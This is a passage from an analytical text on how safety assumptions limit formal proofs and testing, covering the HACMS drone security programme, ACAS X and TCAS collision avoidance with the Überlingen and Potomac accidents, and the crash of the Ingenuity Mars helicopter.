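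Cofer and colleagues state that most of Trusted Build was not formally verified. Fisher and colleagues write that the air team proved the quadcopter's software memory-safe, but Rockwell Collins describes a formal proof that Ivory always compiles to memory-safe code as still in progress. Little Bird's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, and Boeing's original code still performed the helicopter's innermost control. The team accepted this operating system because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world, so the flight computer's security depended on the assumption that the mission computer's isolation held. That isolation depended on the processor, and Boeing had to replace Little Bird's old one because it lacked the necessary functions.

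### The red team's attacks

DARPA hired a "red team" to attack the vehicles, made up of Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, the security firm Assured Information Security, and Oxford University. The testers had all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they took part in design meetings. At the start they had six weeks with each vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. They broke into Little Bird within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

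The programme then ran in three phases of 18 months, and the red team assessed the vehicles again after each. For the two aircraft, it went as follows:

| Stage | Quadcopter | Little Bird | Outcome of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original software, unencrypted radio link | Boeing's original software | The red team took control of both |
| Phase 1 | Flight and communication software largely rewritten in Ivory | Original mission software running on top of seL4 | Remote attacks failed |
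| Phase 2 | New mission computer with seL4 | Part of the mission software rewritten in Ivory | Attacks from inside non-critical components failed to spread |
| Phase 3 | New software throughout | Parts of the flight control software rewritten in Ivory | No exploitable weakness in the re-engineered parts |

After six weeks of failed attacks on the Phase 1 quadcopter, a penetration tester at DARPA called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". In the later phases, the red team started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. It could run its own programs, with full administrator rights, in the partition of the mission computer that held the camera software, but it did not get out of that partition. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's conclusion that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The red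 team found no memory corruption, faults in mathematical operations or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed in the final phase.

In February 2017 Boeing flew Little Bird in Arizona while it was under cyberattack. The red team had tampered with a maintenance device, which disabled the camera when the helicopter ran its old software. With the new software, the malicious program stayed in the partition that recorded data. This attack went beyond the programme's threat model, since somebody had to plug the device in. Boeing also simulated an attempt to lure the helicopter out of its permitted area through a compromised camera, and the new software stopped the helicopter before it reached the boundary.

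DARPA's online case study, *HACMS*, presents the flight as proof of great confidence, because DARPA was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots. Rockwell Collins is more cautious, explaining that Little Bird generally flew with a safety pilot who could disable and override the autonomous system, which kept the flight safe whatever the team had changed in the mission software. So the flight shows that the new software flew the helicopter normally and withstood two prepared attacks. The red team's weeks of searching are better evidence of how the software handles attacks that nobody had prepared.

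### What remained at the end

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report on its part of the programme, repeats much of the praise but also lists weaknesses that remained in the finished vehicles.

Some of them came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. The testers got one of the air vehicles to violate a geofence, a boundary that an aircraft must not cross. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its braking strength was poorly modeled. In both cases the problem was in the specification itself, so proving that the software met it would not have revealed the problem.

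As in the stopping-distance calculation, a vehicle that cannot brake as hard as its model assumes starts braking too late. An attacker can exploit this without access to the software by bringing the vehicle and an obstacle together under conditions that the model gets wrong. Draper Laboratory does not say which ground vehicle crashed. For the transporter, at least, a single braking figure would be hard to choose, because a heavy truck takes longer to stop when it is loaded.

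Draper Laboratory's report doesn't name the aircraft that broke its geofence or explain how it happened, and leaves the details to separate assessments of each vehicle. The geofence that Boeing added to Little Bird, a two-dimensional rectangle, suggests how this could happen. The software rejected any route that crossed the edge. During flight, it compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary and ordered it to hover or circle if a violation was imminent. To judge that, the software needs a model of how fast the helicopter can stop or turn. If the model is too optimistic, perhaps because of a strong tailwind, the check can work as specified and still come too late.

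The geofence also departs from the air team's assumption about authorised users, because the software refuses a route even when a legitimate operator uploads it. It was evidently meant to protect against operators' mistakes as well as forged commands.

The finished vehicles also had communications vulnerabilities. Draper Laboratory calls this an unsurprising result, because DARPA and the teams had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope. The exclusion covered more than jamming, but Draper's report does not list what else it covered. Working by hand, testers on the programme found a replay attack, in which somebody records a genuine message and sends it again later, and Draper's researchers showed that their verification tool could find it too. Because the copied message is well formed and carries valid credentials, a vehicle that obeys a copy of an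 order its owner gave an hour ago may still satisfy its specification, unless the specification's definition of an authorised command requires the command to be fresh.

Finally, Draper Laboratory found that non-experts did not always understand what purposes a tool had been verified for, so they could overestimate its guarantees and build an insecure system. This mattered because the programme wanted people other than the inventors to use its methods. Boeing's engineers had applied the air team's tools to Little Bird with some help, and the ground team designed its toolchain specifically for non-experts.

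### Did the programme succeed?

The strongest evidence of success comes from Little Bird. Its original software was compromised through memory and configuration errors in third-party components. In the later tests, the red team started with full control of such a component and could not reach anything else. seL4's developers had proved this isolation, and the tests gave attackers a good chance to show that it did not hold in practice. Boeing's flights also countered the objection that verified software would be too slow for a real aircraft.

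It is harder to say how much the proofs contributed on the quadcopter. Its original radio link had no encryption, so adding authentication would have blocked the simplest takeovers even without proofs about the code. The air team also changed the architecture, programming language and operating system at about the same time as it introduced proofs. HACMS had no comparison vehicle with the same new design and ordinary, carefully tested code, so the before-and-after results measure the combined effect of all these changes.

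Draper Laboratory's list directly supports the opposing view, that the guarantees extended no further than their assumptions. The testers got through via braking, geofencing and communications, where the specifications were wrong or the programme had excluded the problem. Little Bird's camera is another example. Rockwell Collins counts losing the camera as a mission failure, yet the finished design left most of the camera software as old code in its own partition. Isolation prevents an attacker in that partition from reaching the flight controls, but not from switching off the camera. In a demonstration with the quadcopter, an attacker crashed the camera software, and the operator restored it by restarting the partition over the secure link.

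These two assessments conflict only if "secure" refers to the whole vehicle. DARPA's case study comes close to using the word that way when it states that the system has yet to be hacked and that mathematics guaranteed the attackers' confinement, and it mentions none of the weaknesses that Draper Laboratory reported. According to Fisher's summary, the red team could not disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the first. Draper Laboratory reports that assessments at the end of each phase found many more vulnerabilities, which the teams then removed. Both accounts can be true, because a flaw doesn't always give an attacker a way in and much of each vehicle's software was still old in the early phases. But someone who read only Fisher's summary would probably underestimate how much the teams relied on attackers to find what the proofs did not cover.

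Draper Laboratory's conclusion seems the fairest. It does not think the remaining weaknesses cast doubt on the advances, but it sees work to do in applying the methods across entire systems and helping non-experts check that a formal guarantee expresses the security they want.

### Harmful commands from authorised users

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) revisits the assumption that every command from an authorised user is legitimate. It considers an attacker, such as a disgruntled employee, who controls the ground station and sends harmful commands that are well formed and authenticated. The attacker might open a drone's parachute while it is climbing, or change several control settings, each within its permitted range, to a combination that makes the aircraft unstable. The HACMS air team considered such attacks and decided not to defend against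 them, since it had stated that even destructive commands from an authorised user were legitimate. The paper's statement that HACMS did not consider them is therefore not quite accurate.

Amorim and colleagues add a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether a condition still holds. Their monitor, DATUM, compares each command with rules about message order and values, and blocks commands that break them. This protection depends on the assumption that every command passes through DATUM. An attacker who had taken over the drone's network software could bypass the monitor by sending commands straight to the flight controller. Amorim and colleagues therefore use seL4 to separate the network software from both DATUM and the flight controller. This isolation, which also protected Little Bird's flight controls, prevents the bypass, while DATUM blocks rule-breaking commands that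 isolation alone would let through.

They built this system for two widely used autopilots and tested it in simulation, on an emulated processor. It doesn't require rewriting the autopilot, which may matter in practice because, by their account, the flight software from HACMS is not widely used despite its guarantees.

The monitor's protection depends on rules that people must write. One autopilot's documentation already lists the conditions for opening the parachute: the motors must be on, the aircraft must not be in certain acrobatic modes, it must be above a minimum height, and the barometer must show that it is not climbing. No comparable list exists for deciding whether a drone should fly to a particular place, so this kind of monitor would probably let an attacker with the owner's credentials send the drone to the wrong destination. Military users would also have to decide whether to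 let an operator override the monitor, for example to destroy a drone that is about to fall into enemy hands, but an attacker at the ground station could use the same override. A rule against opening the parachute during a climb protects the drone only while the barometer is accurate.

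## Aircraft collision avoidance: assumptions about pilots and other traffic

An airborne collision avoidance system gives the pilot instructions, and it protects the aircraft only if the pilot follows them. Any safety proof for such a system therefore needs assumptions about how soon and how sharply the pilot responds, and about what the other aircraft does in the meantime.

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS issues traffic advisories, which draw the crew's attention to a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell the crew to change or hold their vertical speed to avoid it. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

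TCAS chooses its advisories using hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks them up in a table calculated in advance. To produce the table, the designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. They assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each advisory, because pilots lose patience with a system that interrupts them too often. An optimisation method then calculated the expected total penalty for every advisory in every situation in the table. In flight, the software estimates the current situation, interpolates between the nearest entries and, with some additional rules, issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

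The scores make ACAS X trade some safety for fewer interruptions, and the designers cannot easily see where it does so. Its score table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, too many for anyone to inspect or for existing proof methods to handle directly.

### The encounter in the proof

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, used the geometry of flight to work out where each advisory is safe, proved the result, and then compared it with the advice in the table. Their model is independent of the designers' Markov decision process, so it does not inherit that model's simplifications.

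The proof concerns two aircraft, the ownship, which carries ACAS X, and the intruder. They must never come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The model assumes the following:

- Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The ownship's pilot begins to comply within 5 seconds of a first advisory, or within 3 seconds of one that strengthens it.
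- The pilot then accelerates up or down, as advised, at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (g/4) or more, or g/3 for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.
- Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down in any way within a limit, typically g/2.

Jeannin and colleagues write that the restrictions on the two flight paths made the verification possible but weaken the guarantee. The delays and accelerations are symbols in the proof, so the proof holds for any values. Specific values matter only when someone applies the result to a particular aircraft and crew.

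### Where an advisory is safe

Suppose that ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. Let v be the aircraft's vertical speed when the pilot starts to comply, v_lo the advised speed and a_lo the minimum acceleration. The slowest climb that still complies gains the following height after t seconds:

hₙ(t) = v·t + a_lo·t²/2, until the aircraft reaches v_lo

hₙ(t) = v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/2a_lo, from then on

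Every other response that complies puts the aircraft at least this high. If the intruder starts at a distance r and a relative height h, and the aircraft approach each other at speed r_v, the advisory is safe if at every moment

|r − r_v·t| > 500 ft or h < hₙ(t) − 100 ft

In words, the intruder is always either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. To allow for the pilot's delay, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the pilot accelerates downwards as hard as the limit permits before responding.

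This worst case has a large effect. Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 1,000 ft/s (about 590 knots). The ownship must climb 100 ft before the two are 500 ft apart.

| Before complying, the pilot | Time to gain 100 ft | Distance needed when the advisory comes |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing, because the response is immediate | 5.6 s | about 6,000 ft |
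| flies level for 5 s | 10.6 s | about 11,000 ft |
| accelerates downwards at g/2 for 5 s | 44.7 s | about 45,000 ft |

In the last case the aircraft is descending at about 4,800 ft/min when the pilot starts to comply. It then needs more than 7 nautical miles, the upper end of the range Jeannin and colleagues give for a typical encounter. They concede that such a pilot "may be unrealistic". Assuming less extreme pilot behavior gives a more useful region, but a real pilot is more likely to violate that assumption.

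The theorem covers whole encounters, in which ACAS X may change its advice any number of times, as long as each new advisory meets the condition when issued. It may also issue no advisory, as long as some advisory would still be safe after the system's delay and the pilot's. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They also proved that the formula above, which refers to every moment of the flight, is equivalent to a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly for each entry in the table.

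### What the comparison found

In the 2015 version of the work, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the region with Run 12, a development version of the tables from July 2014. They examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory, and assumed that the pilot responds immediately. The advice failed the condition in 44,306 of them, about 1%. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to be provably safe, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have met the condition.

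In one example, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min, and the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead, 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. The horizontal gap shrinks at 200 ft/s, so it closes after 20 seconds. If the ownship keeps climbing, it passes the intruder's height after about 10 seconds, while they are still some 1,900 ft apart, and is 560 ft above the intruder when the gap closes. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at g/4, the ownship gains only about 68 ft more, and the intruder is about 30 ft above it when the gap closes. Following the advice therefore causes a near-collision that continuing to climb would have avoided, unless ACAS X corrects itself in time. The ACAS X team had found the same fault through simulation and was already fixing it in a later version.

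ACAS X tends to begin with a mild advisory and strengthen it only if necessary. When its designers saw the first results, they objected that the safety condition was too strict. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it so. They derived a second region for safeable advisories, with upper limits on how sharply the pilot may climb or descend. These limits are needed because the aircraft's position when the second advisory arrives depends on how the pilot followed the first.

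They then checked Run 13 at all 648 billion situations stored in its tables, using 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They applied the strict condition to the 196 billion situations with no previous advisory and found about 15 billion counterexamples, situations where the table's advice failed and another advisory would have passed. Under the weaker condition, they found between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of all situations.

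In one of these remaining counterexamples, ACAS X advises the ownship to maintain its descent. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min, 300 ft below an intruder that is descending at 3,000 ft/min, and the two aircraft are approaching each other slowly. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder catches up whatever advisory follows. An initial order to climb, or not to descend, would have been safe.

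These counts are hard to interpret as a measure of risk. The designers chose the stored situations to make the system perform well, and some situations occur far more often than others. Assuming a slower pilot can also reduce the number of counterexamples, because more situations then have no provably safe advisory and drop out of the count. With almost no free acceleration, for example, the count under the weaker condition fell from 266 million for an immediate response to 32 million for a 5-second delay, while the number of situations with no provably safe advisory rose from 11.0 to 11.6 billion.

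These results do not verify ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the points stored in its tables, whereas the real system interpolates between them, and they assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Their conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so some counterexamples pose no danger. Both runs were development versions, and the results do not carry over to tables in service. The proof was most useful for finding suspicious cases, which they passed to the designers as test encounters.

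### An intruder that can manoeuvre

In this work the intruder always holds its vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), by Rachel Cleaveland, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, relaxes that assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The ownship's pilot tries in good faith to avoid a collision, while the intruder's pilot decides independently and may, perhaps out of confusion, make a collision more likely. An advisory counts as safe only if it works against every maneuver the model allows the intruder. The model must still limit the intruder's movement, because no advisory could protect an aircraft from another that can move without restriction.

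The assumption about the ownship's pilot has lasted longer. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the first of the ACAS X models to demonstrate a method for transferring proofs, describes the models as safe under assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time. The table assumes less about the pilot than the proofs do, since it records whether the pilot was complying with the previous advisory and uses this to score the next one.

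### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were converging at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 ft. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report of the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders.

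The controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 ft, and its crew complied. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. "It says 'climb'", one of the Tupolev's pilots said. The instructor, whom the investigators regard as the pilot in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft near Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

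In the 1990s John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch proved by hand that TCAS would keep two aircraft apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues point out that the proof assumes one aircraft is advised to climb and the other to descend. That assumption held at Überlingen, where TCAS issued sensible advisories, but the assumption that both crews would follow them failed.

The Boeing's crew complied with their advisory, but their response fell short of what the later ACAS X proof assumes. They disconnected the autopilot about 2 seconds after the advisory, well within the 5 seconds that the proof allows, but they manoeuvred gently. The vertical acceleration changed by only about 0.1 g, and the aircraft took some 14 seconds from the advisory to reach a descent of 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who waited the full 5 seconds and then accelerated at g/4 would have reached that rate in about 8 seconds. The Boeing nevertheless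 descended 1,110 ft before the collision and would have passed well below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed at 36,000 ft.

The BFU named the crew's manoeuvre against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes. As a systemic cause, it found that the rules on TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no single clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller tells them, unless this would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, and it called for better training. It also called for technology to transmit advisories to controllers automatically.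 The Boeing's crew had reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not notice it.

### How often pilots follow advisories

Rules and training can make an assumption about pilots more likely to hold, but only measurement can show how often it does. For years nobody had reliable figures. According to the *TCAS RA Survey* by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, earlier estimates of the share of resolution advisories that pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%.

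In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski analysed radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58%, the crew did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, though almost a third of crews were still not flying it correctly. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and pilots put the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34%.

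The results were worse for orders to climb or descend, which require the most from pilots. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with these orders never exceeded 30%, regardless of how long the advisory lasted, and that about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed even with a "generous" margin. Because of that margin, some responses accepted in the study may still be weaker than the proof assumes.

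These figures don't measure how much danger resulted. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study is "not well placed" to settle this directly, although it assumes that a wrong response may fail to prevent a collision. Two aircraft can miss each other even when both crews ignore their advisories. Some crews may also have had good reason not to comply, since pilots may disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. But a proof that assumes compliance covers only encounters in which pilots comply, and these appear to be a minority in European airspace.

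TCAS must also be switched on and working. EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (2021) found that every day a number of aircraft fly in the busiest part of European airspace with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

One remedy is to rely less on the pilot's reactions. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows pilots which way to steer. When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, engineers can test and verify the response instead of assuming it, though the pilot still has to leave the autopilot engaged. Airbus also has a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

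### Washington, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The pilots received no resolution advisory, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

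According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because the jet was below the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing them. The limit makes sense because an order to descend is dangerous close to the ground, and aircraft near a busy airport are often close together in normal operations. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

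Below that altitude, TCAS can give only traffic advisories. FAA guidance, which the jet's operator had adopted, told crews to look for the traffic but prohibited them from manoeuvring solely because of a traffic advisory (NTSB 2026, human performance slides). Avoiding a collision then depended on the controller and on the pilots seeing the other aircraft. The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, and they could not hear its transmissions because it was on a separate radio frequency. The helicopter's crew believed they had the jet in sight, and they were flying above the published altitude for their route.

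At Überlingen an assumption failed within the conditions that TCAS was meant to handle, whereas the Potomac collision happened at an altitude where TCAS issues no resolution advisories, a limit that its designers had chosen and documented. A contract for the jet's TCAS would therefore count as satisfied throughout, and neither better pilot compliance nor a more accurate proof would have helped. The fault lay in how the surrounding system, including the helicopter routes and air traffic control, compensated for the limit. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

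*Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the US pilots' union ALPA, lists NTSB recommendations to change the design and charting of helicopter routes, separate helicopters vertically from approach and departure paths, and move new and existing aircraft to ACAS X. According to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the first item on the NTSB's list is ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft, but only those that broadcast them.

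The NTSB also tested ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters that is still under development. Its *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that in simulation, installing ACAS Xr on the helicopter reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 50%, without changing the altitudes at which the jet's TCAS inhibits advisories. Advisories in the helicopter could therefore partly compensate for those missing in the jet, if the helicopter's pilots followed them.

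## The Ingenuity Mars helicopter: assumptions about terrain

Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter that NASA sent to Mars with the Perseverance rover, made the first powered, controlled flight on another planet in April 2021. It flew without a pilot and navigated using camera images of the ground, which its designers assumed would be flat and pebbly. Over almost three years it flew 72 times, often over rougher terrain, and its last flight ended in a crash on nearly featureless sand.

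No formal proof supported the claim that Ingenuity would land gently. *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and their partners checked the design. No place on Earth reproduces all the conditions on Mars at once, so they simulated whole flights, flew a copy of the helicopter in a vacuum chamber filled to the density of Martian air, and tested the navigation system outdoors on a commercial drone. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) later formally modelled the helicopter's software, but did so to analyse the timing of its computations. The flat, pebbly ground was therefore an engineering assumption and not a premise of a proof, though it limited what the tests could show much as a premise limits what a proof can show.

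### Measuring motion from pictures of the ground

Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer Ingenuity. Before each flight, the team uploaded a list of waypoints. Mars has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field, so the helicopter had to estimate its own position, velocity and tilt in the air.

An inertial sensor measured acceleration and rotation, and the software added up these measurements to track the motion. Small errors accumulate quickly. If the tilt estimate is wrong by 1°, the software counts a small part of Mars's gravity (3.7 m/s²) as sideways acceleration, and its estimate of horizontal speed drifts by about 0.065 m/s every second. After 12 seconds, the estimate is wrong by almost 0.8 m/s. Ingenuity had to touch down with a horizontal speed of 0.5 m/s or less to avoid damage or tipping over.

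Two more sensors kept these errors in check. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second, which corrected the height and vertical speed. A downward-looking camera took 30 images a second, and the navigation algorithm, MAVeN, used them to correct the horizontal speed and the tilt in a repeating cycle:

1. In a base image, the software picks out corner-like spots that contrast strongly with their surroundings, up to 28 in each of nine tiles.
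2. It calculates where each spot lies on the ground by extending the line of sight from the camera until it meets an assumed flat plane.
3. It predicts from the inertial measurements where the spots should appear in the images that follow, and searches for them there.
4. It uses the differences between the predicted and the actual places to correct the estimate of the helicopter's motion.

The helicopter replaces its base image about three times a second. It therefore measures its movement relative to ground it saw a moment ago rather than to a map, so small position errors accumulate over a flight.

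The flat-plane assumption matters because a camera alone measures only angles. If the helicopter moves a short distance d at height h, a spot directly below shifts by an angle of about d/h. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021), a set of slides by an engineer on the navigation team, gives the width of one pixel as 3.6 thousandths of a radian, or 1.8 cm of ground from a height of 5 m. From that height, a spot on top of a 1 m boulder is only 4 m below the camera, so it shifts by d/4 instead of d/5, as if the helicopter had moved 25% further. The software discards spots that disagree strongly with the flat plane, and a lone boulder does little harm.

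During the last metre of the descent, the software ignored the camera and the rangefinder because the rotors might kick up dust. At the planned descent speed of 1 m/s this lasted about a second, too short for the inertial sensor to drift far. But any existing error in the horizontal speed would remain at touchdown.

### The terrain its designers expected

Grip and colleagues explicitly assumed that the height of the terrain would vary over short distances by about 10% of the flight height, or half a metre at the usual 5 m. They listed sensitivity to rough terrain and gradual drift in position and heading as MAVeN's two main disadvantages. In return, the algorithm needed little computing power, worked while the helicopter hovered, and had proved robust in simulations and experiments.

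The trade made sense for this mission. NASA planned up to five flights in 30 days to show that a helicopter could fly on Mars at all. Each would last about 90 seconds and begin and end in an area the team had already inspected for obstacles and slopes, so it could choose flat ground. The team also simulated 247 flights over ground more uneven than it expected, and every touchdown stayed well within the limits.

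The design paper's table of assumed conditions gives ranges for air density, wind, gusts and the slope of the landing area, but not for how much visual detail the ground must have. The engineers knew that the camera needed something to track, and they varied the texture in their simulations. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) notes that vision-based systems generally assume enough visual texture, and that large Martian sand dunes lack it. The pebbles at Ingenuity's first airfield supplied plenty of texture, so a precise minimum would have made no difference there.

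### Beyond the test field

Ingenuity completed its five flights in about a month, and NASA then kept it flying as a scout for Perseverance. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explained in Inside Unmanned Systems' *JPL* that the new phase was "at higher risk" and would stretch the helicopter's limits on height, distance and speed. It might also cross less even ground. "How less flat is not factored in an explicit way", he said. Delaune's slides compare the design with the first 16 flights:

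| | Design | Flown by December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flights | 5 | 16 |
| Height above ground | 5 m | 12 m |
| Longest distance | 300 m | 625 m |
| Longest duration | 90 s | 170 s |

The 625 m flight was Flight 9, on 5 July 2021, a shortcut across the sand ripples and rocks of a region named Séítah. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* describes "a week of heightened apprehension" before it. The main worry was an error in heading. If the ground on the left is higher than the ground on the right, spots on the left sweep past the camera faster, as they do when the helicopter turns slightly to the right. NASA wrote that the algorithm tries to attribute this pattern to the helicopter's motion, so the helicopter may fly off in the wrong direction. The team could not remove the flat-ground assumption in time, but they reduced its effect by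 having the helicopter fly more slowly over the rougher parts, according to Gizmodo's *Ingenuity Helicopter Takes an Ambitious Shortcut on Mars in Record-Breaking Ninth Flight* (2021).

Ingenuity landed safely with a position error of 38.5 m, about 6% of the distance flown. Drift on the test flights had been 1 to 2%. Delaune attributes the difference to sharp slopes, and adds that the velocity estimates stayed accurate enough for smooth flight. The team could tolerate a position error if the landing area was large enough.

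A software update in November 2022 relaxed the assumption that the ground was flat. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) reports that the update used digital elevation maps of the crater so that the navigation system could distinguish a rise in the ground from a movement of the helicopter. The update also let Ingenuity choose the safest landing spot it could see. Accurate navigation now depended on an accurate map instead of flat ground. Neither change could help where the ground had no features for the camera to track.

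### The last three flights

By January 2024, Ingenuity had reached a part of the crater full of steep, relatively featureless sand ripples. Travis Brown, the team's chief engineer, later said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though its performance was still within the range seen on past flights. On Flight 71, the navigation problems triggered an emergency landing.

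The designers had provided only one response, an emergency landing. The helicopter had no safe mode to wait in, because it was unstable without constant control and Ingenuity's battery lasted a few minutes at most. Grip and colleagues had acknowledged that the ground below might be worse than the planned landing site. A gentle landing also depends on a good velocity estimate, and the loss of features over the sand had just spoiled Ingenuity's. It came down at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, then bounced and ploughed through the sand, apparently without damage.

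Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and determine its location. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), it climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began its descent after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds Ingenuity was on the ground and out of contact. The flight plan included no sideways travel, but even a vertical descent needs horizontal corrections. For those 12 seconds the helicopter relied largely on its inertial sensor, and a tilt error of 1° over that time would have been enough to exceed the landing limit.

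Engineers from JPL and AeroVironment, which built the rotors, investigated the accident and judge this sequence most likely. The navigation errors left the helicopter moving fast sideways at touchdown, and it hit the slope of a sand ripple hard, which made it pitch and roll. The sudden change in attitude bent the spinning blades beyond their design loads, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so badly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and power demand rose until communications failed.

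### How certain the account is

Grip said that several scenarios fit the data and that this one is the most likely. Flight data show directly that the navigation system ran short of features, but the fast sideways landing is an inference from photographs of the disturbed sand. The bending of the blades is also an inference, based on a structural analysis and on the damage, which was similar on all four blades. The bending explanation replaced an earlier one. In January 2024, Scientific American reported that the damage suggested the rotor had struck the ground.

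The order of events around touchdown is the least well supported part of the explanation. Grip told the briefing that fatigue, or unnoticed damage from Flight 71, might have caused the blades to break just before landing. NASA's first statement is consistent with this, since it put the loss of contact about 1 metre above the surface, but that may only be the height at which the last data got through. If the blades were damaged on Flight 71, the featureless sand would still be the underlying cause, but the terrain would matter less if they broke from fatigue. The investigators also say that steep local slopes may have contributed, in which case the assumption of flat ground would have played some part along with the lack of texture.

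### Widening an operating domain by experience

NASA had good reasons to keep flying. The helicopter had already done what it was built for, nobody was on board, and a scout that stayed over its test field would have been no use to a rover that was driving away. Ingenuity flew more than 30 times farther than planned. By that measure, the decision to leave the original operating domain was a success, and the crash was a risk the team had knowingly taken.

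It is less clear what those flights showed about the next one. Most of the rough ground that Ingenuity crossed was rocky, and rocks violate the assumption that the ground is flat but provide the texture the system needs. The flights repeatedly showed that the system tolerated uneven ground, with some drift in position. When the engineers pushed the system beyond its normal limits in outdoor tests on Earth, it also mainly lost accuracy in horizontal position, which matters less for stability than velocity does. Over the sand, the velocity estimate failed. Dozens of landings elsewhere provided little evidence about this kind of failure, because the camera had enough to track on those flights.

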